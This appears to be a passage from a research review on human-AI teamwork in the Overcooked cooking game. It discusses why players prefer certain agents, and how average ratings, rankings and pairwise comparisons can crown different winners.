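Players' comments about the human-aware agents are consistent with this. One player complained that the version without GAMMA ignored the onions they had put on the counter and got in the way. A player paired with the GAMMA version said they only had to put onions out and the agent did the rest. The two agents delivered a similar number of soups, but the first player had done some of their work for nothing.

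Small inconveniences to the player can also leave the score unchanged because it moves in steps of 20 points. In the games Kang and colleagues recorded, teams averaged between 1.2 and 2.9 deliveries per minute, depending on the agent. If an agent holds a player up for two seconds, the team will often still deliver the same number of soups, even though the player had to wait.

No study here directly measured the effort of working around an agent. Collision counts capture part of it, but they miss the effort of players who have learned to avoid collisions. Someone who walks the long way round an agent all game may have no blocked moves, so the count may not distinguish that agent from one that steps aside.

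Wanting less work can't fully explain which agents people like, because players also complain about agents that leave them too little to do. One player's first objection to the human-aware agent without GAMMA was that it "did everything by himself". Similar discomfort had led Yu and colleagues to slow their agents down.

### Predictable partners

An agent that behaves consistently is easier to plan around. The player can take the free pot or wait for a hand-off without checking at every step what the agent is doing. Comments in the study by Liang and colleagues support this, but FCP with GAMMA was more consistent than plain FCP and scored about twice as much, so players may have liked the steadier play, the higher score or both.

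Predictability alone is not enough. A player in the study by Sarkar and colleagues described the self-play agent in Coordination Ring as consistently bad. The 2019 self-play agents followed a fixed, completely predictable delivery route, and the player still had to be the one to move.

Players may mean two things when they call a partner predictable. The agent's moves may make sense at first sight because they fit what a sensible cook would do, or they may be strange but regular, so that the player can anticipate them after seeing them a few times. In a one-minute game, players benefit mostly from the first kind of predictability. The second kind helps only if the player meets the agent again, so these studies probably understate how much people could come to value a rigid but regular partner.

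The complaint that CoMeDi broke the player's flow is also about regularity. CoMeDi was the most flexible of the four agents, which was a disadvantage here. Each of its moves may have been reasonable on its own, but the agent departed from a routine the player had settled into.

### Control over the division of work

People may also want a say in who does what. *Controllable Complementarity* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2025) provides the best evidence, from two experiments with agents trained by behavior shaping, a method that lets a person directly adjust how the agent plays. In the first experiment, the controls were hidden, and the agents still worked well compared with self-play agents. In the second, players found their partners more effective and more enjoyable when they could control the partners' behavior.

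This is stronger evidence than a comment because the experiment varied control itself, but it doesn't show why control helps. A player who tells the agent to leave the deliveries alone may enjoy being in charge, or may be responding to a smoother game, since the setting also removes a conflict at the serving point.

People in ordinary studies have no such controls, and the closest they get is an agent that leaves them part of the work. One player in Cramped Room liked the self-play agent because it "trusted me more than the others", although it ranked only third of four on score in that kitchen. It waited for the player to fetch the plate and deliver the soup, while the other agents rushed to do it themselves. Another player called XP lazy for similar behaviour, holding a plate while the player cooked. Players can see waiting as trust or as idleness, depending on which job the agent leaves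 to them.

In *Human-AI Collaboration: Trade-offs Between Performance and Preferences*, Mayer, Karny and colleagues (2025) studied this preference in a different collaborative task. They built five agents that differed in how, and how much, they accounted for the person's actions. People played with some of the agents, rated their traits and chose between them in pairs. People preferred agents that were considerate of their actions over agents that only maximised performance. Their choices also suggested that they disliked unequal contributions, as if they wanted a meaningful share of the work.

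Mayer and colleagues found that an agent could become more likeable without lowering the team's performance. So people don't have to choose between a partner they like and one that scores well unless they are slower than the agent at the job they want to keep. In Cramped Room, an agent that steps back from deliveries lowers the team's score only slightly if the player is already standing beside the pot with a plate, and more if the player is still learning the keys.

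Control has the best experimental support of the explanations considered here. Unlike effort, it also explains the complaints about agents that do too much.

### Scores at a ceiling

If every team is already scoring as much as the kitchen allows, a better partner can't raise the score and only the ratings can differ. Yu and colleagues offered this explanation for the similar scores in Coordination Ring. Chaudhary and colleagues made a similar suggestion for Counter Circuit, where the scores of GOAT, MEP and MEP with GAMMA did not differ significantly.

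The earlier scores from Liang and colleagues give some reason to doubt it. In the same kitchen, MEP with GAMMA averaged 81 points with people, while GAMMA HA averaged 91. If the agents in the two studies were of similar quality, MEP with GAMMA scored about half a soup less than another agent had already scored. The three agents could also have tied because the study was too small to separate them.

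Even a real ceiling on scores would explain only why the scores are equal, not why players like one agent more. That preference would still have to come from something like effort or control. A ceiling also can't explain the result in Multi-strategy Counter, where GOAT scored much higher but was not rated much less frustrating.

Skilled players on simple layouts may well reach a ceiling. As a general explanation, it is the weakest of the four.

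### How the question can change the winner

Researchers have measured liking in several ways. Yu and colleagues compared agents in pairs. Yang and colleagues asked for a final ranking and reported which agent came first most often. Kang and colleagues averaged the ratings given after each game. These methods can produce different winners from the same player opinions.

Suppose nine players rate agents A, B and C from 1 to 7 and would rank them in the same order as their ratings.

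| Number of players | Rating of A | Rating of B | Rating of C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | B, C, A |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 3 | A, C, B |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 6 | C, A, B |

A has the highest average rating at 4.8, ahead of C at 4.1 and B at 3.3. B has the most first places with four, while A has three and C has two. C wins both of its pairwise comparisons, because five of the nine players prefer it to B and six prefer it to A.

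A has the highest average rating because three players are very enthusiastic about it. B is the first choice of the largest group, but everyone else ranks it last. Few players like C best, but a majority prefers it to either A or B. If A also had the highest game score, a study that used average ratings would find that liking and score agree, while one that counted first choices or compared the agents in pairs would find that they diverge.

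Average ratings reflect how strongly people feel, which matters if one habit is mildly irritating and another makes the game unbearable. But comparing them requires players to use the scale in the same way, and one person's 5 may be another's 3. Players also rate the first agent before they have anything to compare it with, and over a study of 35 games, their idea of a good partner may change. Liang and colleagues found that people's scores rose over successive games, and about half of their players described themselves as new to Overcooked. Varying the order of the agents spreads this effect across them, but it does not make an individual's first and last ratings comparable.

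Asking players to rank the agents at the end avoids the problem of different scales, since each player compares the agents directly, but it relies on memory. This is manageable with three agents, as in Burrito. With nine one-minute partners, people are likely to remember the last one and any that did something striking, such as freezing in a doorway. Choosing between two agents just after playing with both relies less on memory, but nine agents make 36 pairs, too many for one person to try.

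The wording of the questions matters too. Yu and colleagues asked which agents helped most, and Yang and colleagues asked which were easiest to work with. An agent that does nearly all the cooking could rank first for helping and last for giving the player something to do. Questions about particular habits are more useful here than a general rating because they at least show what the player was reacting to, though a player can rate an agent poorly for blocking and still want it as a partner.

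### Ratings of a first meeting

People gave most of these ratings after a single game with the agent in a given kitchen. None of the 35 games in the study by Kang and colleagues repeated an earlier combination of agent type and kitchen.

The study by Sarkar and colleagues allowed a second game, and one player's opinion of XP changed between the two. In the first, the player and XP both went clockwise round the ring, and the player called it perfect. In the second, XP seemed too lazy to pick up an onion or a plate. If the study had stopped after one game, this player would presumably have rated XP highly.

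Opinions could also improve. The first time an agent walks through the player on its way to the serving point, it surprises the player and wastes several steps. By the fifth game, the player may step aside without thinking, or may be thoroughly tired of being the one who moves. The score could be the same in either case, and a rating from the first minute is a poor guide to which will happen.
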